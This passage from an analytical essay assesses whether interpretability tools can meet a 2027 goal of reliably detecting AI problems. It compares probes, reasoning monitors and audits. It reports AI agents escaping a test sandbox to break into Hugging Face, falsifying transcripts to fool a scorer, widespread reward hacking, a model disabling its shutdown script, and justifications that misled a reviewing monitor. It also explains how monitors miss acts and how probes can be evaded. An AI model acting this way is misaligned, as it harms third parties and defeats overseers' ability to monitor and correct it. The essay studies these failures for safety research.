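Also in July, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used.

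These transcripts were unusually unreliable evidence. The agents had researched how to edit or delete them because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

Investigators who doubt a transcript can sometimes check the model's activations, which they can recompute by running the original text through the model again if they have its weights. In this case, investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its researchers couldn't either. Henry reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. This suggests that interpretability contributed nothing to the public explanation, though it may have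 been used in unpublished work.

OpenAI thinks a black-box method would have been enough to stop the intrusion. It says its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend the main model, a research model, for production, so the usual audit before release might never have covered it.

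An audit might still have found a related tendency. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of its production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. If the same connection holds for OpenAI's models, frequent cheating in training could be a warning sign of much worse behaviour.

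In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Black-box tests could have found both faults, since they are visible in a model's behaviour. But "alignment tests" could cover black-box or interpretability methods, so this evidence isn't enough to credit interpretability with the decision. The case shows why the strict scoring rule has to count problems caught before release as well as public incidents.

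### Goodfire's monitor for reward hacking

A monitor can stop a bad act that an audit failed to predict, and probes are the obvious white-box tool because they take so little compute to run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).

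The researchers started with simple, made-up coding examples. They recorded a model's activations on examples with and without reward hacking and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average activation with hacking − average activation without hacking

This gives a direction v in the space of activations. In the simplest kind of probe, the monitor computes the score v · h for each new activation h (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results) and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

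The researchers checked what the direction represented by looking for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in real work. Another was about an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These passages are good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, rather than a quirk of the coding examples.

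A high score may not mean that the model is cheating. Like the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the direction can be active merely because the text is about cheating, so the probe might give a high score to a model that is reviewing someone else's code. The same doubt applies to the title's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking.

Goodfire tested three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples range from copying a remembered solution word for word to reasoning about hidden tests. Many developers would worry much more about some of these than others.

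With hacking this common, a monitor can easily look good. Suppose a probe has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The share of its alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often models hack:

| Share of runs with hacking | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 96% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 1% | 7% |

When 96% of runs involve hacking, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. The probe would be most useful for finding faulty training tasks, where hacking is common and a false alarm does little harm, and much less useful for catching rare cheating in ordinary customer sessions.

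Goodfire says its probes detect the signal "quite effectively" and catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss. To measure the probes' added value, a judge would subtract the number of hacks that only the reasoning monitors caught from the number that only the probes caught.

Probes add very little computation. If an activation contains 8,000 numbers, the simplest probe needs 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model that uses 30 billion weights per token needs at least 30 billion. (These sizes are illustrative.) The probe therefore adds less than a millionth to the computation. Goodfire calls the alternative, a second language model that judges every output, slow and prohibitively expensive. Developers could combine the two by using a probe to select which outputs the second model reviews. Anthropic used a similar two-step process when it searched 481 million transcripts for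 further incidents. A first scan for signs of internet access reduced them to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed only those.

The probes also need to work in settings unlike the one they were trained in. Goodfire says they generalise well beyond their training data, and moving from toy coding examples to long agent tasks would be a substantial step, though a smaller one than working on a model that has learned to evade them. Henry, who develops probes, cites research in which Bailey and colleagues drove a probe's hit rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over training.

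Developers have both, so Amodei's warning against training on interpretability's outputs applies here too. Goodfire mostly proposes safer uses, such as pausing a run or finding and fixing the broken tasks that encourage cheating. These put less direct pressure on the model to hide the signal.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells an interpretability product called Silico. The post appears on a site that links to pricing and product demonstrations. But the company used open models, so independent researchers can repeat the work without its permission.

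### Catching an act and diagnosing a model

Anthropic checked whether its existing monitors would have caught three of its own incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe classifiers for hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's filter for dangerous actions | 66% of actions blocked | 7% | 55% |
| A Claude model reviewing transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | Caught, but probably only because the model described the harm | About 50% during the attack |

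Mythos 5 justified its actions in its written reasoning on the grounds that the environment was simulated, and this argument also misled the Claude reviewer. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

The probe classifiers raised flags despite the argument, but they may have been detecting hacking of any kind. Anthropic's full hacking filters fire within the first 7,000 tokens of these exercises, probably because the instructions describe an offensive hacking task. The probes also flagged many turns before any of the models had reached the internet. They can recognise hacking, but these results don't show that they can distinguish a permitted target from a forbidden one. Such filters raise so many alarms in legitimate security tests that Anthropic turns them off, which is why they weren't running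 during the incidents.

Long tasks make false alarms harder to control. The Mythos 5 incident lasted about 1,880 actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 85% of harmless runs of that length. To interrupt only 1% of them, it could raise only about one false alarm per 187,000 actions. Catching at least one of several bad actions is easier, since a monitor that catches 40% of them would miss ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. But errors on neighbouring actions are rarely independent. A monitor that misunderstands the situation may be wrong for hundreds of actions, as the Claude reviewer was.

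Even with a perfect monitor, a developer would still have to find out why a model misbehaved. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both broke into a real company's systems, and a monitor could reasonably raise the same alarm for both, but their reasons seem to have been different. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced that share to zero.

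Opus 4.7 therefore needs to learn to check what it is authorised to do, while Mythos 5 needs to stop explaining away evidence that gets in the way of its task. A developer who knew only that both models had triggered an alarm could end the sessions but wouldn't know how to train either model's successor. Anthropic found this difference by editing and replaying transcripts, without needing to read the activations.

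## How research teams have revised their aims

Some builders of white-box tools had lowered their expectations well before the incidents of 2026. In May 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. That December, his team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a related change on 3 December 2026. Only Anthropic adopted the 2027 goal, but all three revisions affect how likely anyone is to meet it.

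### Nanda's doubts about reliability

Nanda criticised an argument he used to believe, that developers who want very reliable safeguards must look inside their models. According to this argument, a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objects that people who make this argument hold those tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

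Nanda concludes that neither kind of method will be highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he isn't attached to the figure. That is a far higher standard than the "most" in Anthropic's 2027 target. By the arithmetic used earlier to score that target, five straight successes are enough to support a hit rate above half, but supporting 99.9% would take almost 3,000 in a row. Nanda could easily be right about superintelligence even if Anthropic meets its goal on the models of 2027.

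Nanda gives six reasons for his pessimism, some of which have held up better than others. He starts with the fact that the tools miss things. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much sparse autoencoders missed at the time. When researchers replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit would require autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

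In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image model whose car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that the network wasn't storing the car feature in those neurons, because nothing later in the network reads it from them.

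He also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. The audits estimate that about 90% of these sides have one main function and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

If these figures hold up, Nanda's first reason becomes much weaker. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weaker responses the audit counts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the leading closed models, whose architectures are secret. The companies could find out. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s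 Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it. Even an auditor who knew what every neuron responds to would still have to work out what the neurons do together.

Nanda also worries about the long tail, his term for the many special-case rules and half-learned habits that models seem to have alongside some clean structure. Nobody has made much progress in understanding it. Cammarata thinks some of this mess is more orderly than it looks. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never occur together. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the clean structure, so the long tail may matter less for detecting deception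 than for predicting everything a model will do.

Auditing games partly solve the difficulty of measuring progress because the organisers know the answer, but only for problems they implanted. Nanda's worry about scale has held up least well. He noted that most of the best results came from toy or outdated models, but within a year Anthropic was using a tool that turned activations into text to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

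His point about proving a negative has held up best. Interpretability may be able to show that a model is deceptive, but if researchers find no deception, they may have missed it. Anthropic conceded much the same in its February 2026 risk report. This is a serious problem for certifying a model as safe, but less so for the 2027 target, which is about finding problems that exist.

The last worry is that a clever model could learn to organise its internals so that the tools can't read them. This is hard to test on real models, because a model that did it successfully would appear to have no problems.

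Nanda himself gives what may be the best general reply, which is that he doesn't feel able to predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research. Amodei also expected to automate much of the work. The agent in AuditBench often had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which suggests that automated labour alone won't be enough. However, that agent was a small model, and its successors should do better.

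### Several imperfect methods

Nanda wants developers to keep interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Developers could use probes, which take little compute, to select outputs for a more intensive check. Interpretability could also make black-box tests harder for a model to recognise as tests, or suggest explanations for strange behaviour that people could verify by other means.

A detection layer can be useful even if it is inaccurate, provided it catches cases the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning catches 80% of bad acts. Adding a probe that catches only 30%, independently of the monitor, raises the total to 86%. A probe that catches 75% would add nothing if the monitor already caught all of those cases, so choosing between the probes by hit rate alone would lead to the wrong choice. Either probe would also bring some false alarms.

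Nanda thought monitoring written reasoning was probably a better place to start than interpretability for the first very powerful systems. He argued that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, so important information should end up in the text. Two months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this approach as promising, but warned that it lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile.

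The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion more than a day early, but the written justifications of Claude Mythos 5 misled the Claude model that reviewed its transcripts. Nanda's argument also gets weaker as models improve, because fewer dangerous tasks will be at the limit of their ability.

Nanda later added a note to his essay apologising for a mistake. He had tried to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but on a closer reading he found that Amodei hadn't explicitly made that claim. Amodei had written that he saw "a realistic path" to reliable diagnosis, and he expected developers to use the scan together with other techniques. Nanda stands by the rest of his argument, which still contradicts Amodei's more modest claim.

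The dispute is mainly about Amodei's longer forecast, that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose even very advanced AI. Nanda's essay gives good reason to doubt that forecast but little reason to doubt the 2027 target, unless "reliably" means something close to 99.9%.

### DeepMind's change of direction

The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision he once had for the field "probably dead". Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained what DeepMind's team was doing instead in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025). The team chooses a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, then a task on today's models that shows whether it is making progress. For example, if the aim is to find hidden goals in future systems, the task could be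 an auditing game. The team tries the simplest methods first. When its researchers explore more freely, they try to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

One reason for the change is that models now cheat, resist shutdown and recognise tests, so researchers can study these behaviours directly instead of preparing for them in toy models. The team also wants results within about ten years, and preferably within two to five, in case AGI comes soon.

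The other reason is disappointment. Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles to full reverse-engineering that they don't expect to go away soon. One is self-repair. When researchers switch off a component to see what it does, other components often compensate, so the component looks less important than it was. Another is that modern agents work through long chains of reasoning and use tools many times, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than the choice of a single word.

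Sparse autoencoders are the team's main cautionary tale. It spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to get better reconstructions from fewer active features. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the tool became useful. The researchers feel they learned little in the first six months. They learned much more once they compared autoencoders with simpler methods on particular tasks:

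| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising a known concept in unfamiliar kinds of data | Mostly no better than ordinary probes, though the team had predicted an advantage |
| Recognising personal information | Better in one study, but worse on English-only data |
| Making a model forget something | Poorly |
| Stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from suspecting a test | Did not beat a direction computed from a single pair of prompts |
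| Finding out how a model tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones | Revealed features that, when turned up or down, changed whether it answered or said it didn't know |
| Extracting a hidden goal | Useful |

The day after the announcement, Nanda gave a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He concluded from results like these that autoencoders are good at suggesting ideas researchers hadn't thought of, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

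This is better news for the 2027 target than it may seem, because ordinary tests are most likely to miss problems nobody has thought of. But the evidence that interpretability is good at finding such problems is more limited. The hidden goal came from the 2025 auditing game, and Nanda and colleagues share the worry that some solutions there amounted to an elaborate search for the incriminating documents. In later tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents won without those documents, but rarely and with a different tool.

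DeepMind's team made autoencoders a lower priority but didn't dismiss them, and others have kept working on them. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme described a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

The team's new approach may involve little interpretability in the sense of reading activations, as its investigation of shutdown resistance shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a test environment. Under the instructions, it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem at a certain point, but it could find and disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown.

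A model that sabotages its own off switch looks like strong evidence of misalignment. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there, because the simple method had worked. (Others later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

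By DeepMind's standards this was a success, and a developer would find the answer useful. But it did not show that white-box tools add value. A team that always starts with the simplest method could solve many problems this way without showing that interpretability can detect any of them.

Nanda and colleagues now count reading a model's reasoning as "black-box interpretability" and include it in their work. Anthropic's target would be much easier to meet under that definition, since reading transcripts already finds many problems. The target would also become nearly meaningless, because almost any careful investigation of a model would count as interpretability.

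DeepMind's team is pursuing something like Anthropic's target in a different way. It has abandoned the complete map that Amodei's "brain scan" seems to need, but its suggested tasks include finding hidden goals and catching models that lie about having run tests. Good results on those two tasks would come much closer to meeting the target than a lower reconstruction error would.

### The case for still trying to understand everything

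Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving his personal view. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by adding lines that print what it is doing. Each attempt yields a little information, and the programmer may form a misleading picture. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

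Gao also argues that developers who don't know why a method works won't know when it is about to stop working. This applies to most of the tools in Anthropic's audits. For example, suppressing a model's awareness of being tested has worked on several Claude models, but nobody can predict whether it will work on the next one.

Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation of a feature and check whether the model still performs well. They can also switch off everything outside a supposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the most demanding tests that Gao and his colleagues can think of. He presents this as plenty of room for improvement, while a sceptic would see it as support for DeepMind's position.

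Researchers have made progress on weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in models it trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the approach could extend to existing models, and the next milestone he mentions is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Even if this work goes well, it is very unlikely to help anyone audit a frontier model by the end of 2027.

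One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because AI models absorb much of the detail of the world and no human could hold all of it in mind. A person might examine only the parts relevant to a given question, but would then have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter also questions whether the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for good approximations, but still wants people to pursue it, partly because it may apply better to very different future systems.

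Other critics object to how pragmatic teams choose their work. One reader of DeepMind's post thought nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to explain in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Nanda and colleagues partly accept this. They disagree among themselves about how much basic science to do, and argue only that the field does too much of it relative to its value. That claim is hard to check, but ambitious work has not disappeared. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on it.

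*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns against always requiring interpretability research to beat black-box methods, which take far fewer resources. Only work that passed this test would continue, whether or not it led to any understanding. The post says natural language autoencoders fail in two ways, since users can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented.

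This warning about research priorities is fair, but it is a poor reason to score the 2027 target more leniently. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the tools find today. If white-box tools find nothing that easier methods miss, the chance that they will lead to deep understanding in 2035 doesn't make the release safer.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain models completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and showing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Over the past year, the team has therefore moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly wants to monitor models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and to find the root causes of unwanted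 behaviour. It still does some basic science, including research on how training generalises, to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's alignment.

The change was more gradual than the announcement makes it look. A year earlier, DeepMind's team had praised the work of Lindsey's group of five as an example of useful interpretability. The group started its experiment on Sonnet 4.5 out of curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. Several of the directions they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it more likely to commit blackmail. If they had aimed only to stop it from mentioning tests, they could have picked one of those directions and concluded that awareness of tests made no difference.

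Lindsey's most important reason is that black-box methods may be getting worse as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The day before Lindsey's piece, UK AISI wrote that people don't yet understand well how effective many monitoring techniques are or where they fail.

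This changes how much interpretability adds, even if the tools don't improve. In the earlier example, a monitor of written reasoning caught 80% of bad acts, and a probe raised the total to 86%. If models write down less and the monitor catches only 50%, the same probe, still catching 30% independently, raises the total to 65%. The probe now adds 15 percentage points instead of 6, but the developer catches far fewer bad acts overall. A rise in added value could therefore be a bad sign, so anyone scoring interpretability should report the total as well.

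The incidents of 2026 also gave the team more to do. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey rightly considers this a natural question for interpretability, but in Anthropic's own investigation the white-box results were inconclusive by themselves. The new priorities seem partly intended to make the tools good enough for work the team already has to do.

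### The verdict on production monitors

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's text-producing tools are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production. The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published took too much compute to apply to every token of a long transcript, so these monitors presumably use a version that needs less compute, sample a few tokens or look only at transcripts that something else has flagged.

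Lindsey's team judges that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is the closest thing to a progress report on the 2027 target from the people doing the work, and it came four weeks before the deadline on its strictest reading. Anthropic's research page is more positive and describes plain-language techniques that make it "easier to detect unsafe behavior". Both statements can be true, because a tool can make detection easier well before it is reliable enough to depend on.

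The verdict doesn't fully settle whether Anthropic has met the target. It concerns monitors, which have to catch individual acts with little compute and very few false alarms, whereas auditors can spend weeks on one model. A primary defence also has to catch more than just "most" bad acts, since no sensible developer would rely solely on a monitor that caught 60% of them. But the target also requires reliability, and it would be odd for Anthropic to announce that interpretability can reliably detect most problems while its own team thinks the tools are too unreliable to depend on.

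Lindsey's update narrows the target in practice, whether or not Anthropic revises the wording. The team is concentrating on problems that models don't reveal in writing, which are a small share of all model problems but probably include the most dangerous ones. It also wants to explain problems that somebody else has already found, which wouldn't count as detection under a strict reading of the target. The audit of Opus 4.6 used white-box tools mainly for this purpose.

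The team has also changed its approach. In 2025, Amodei expected progress to come from mapping more features and circuits, but the team now puts more hope in tools that describe activations without a complete map. That could be faster, but some of the benefits may still come too late. The latest deadline, the end of 2027, was almost 13 months away when Lindsey published the update, so a project that takes the full 18 months would miss it by about five.
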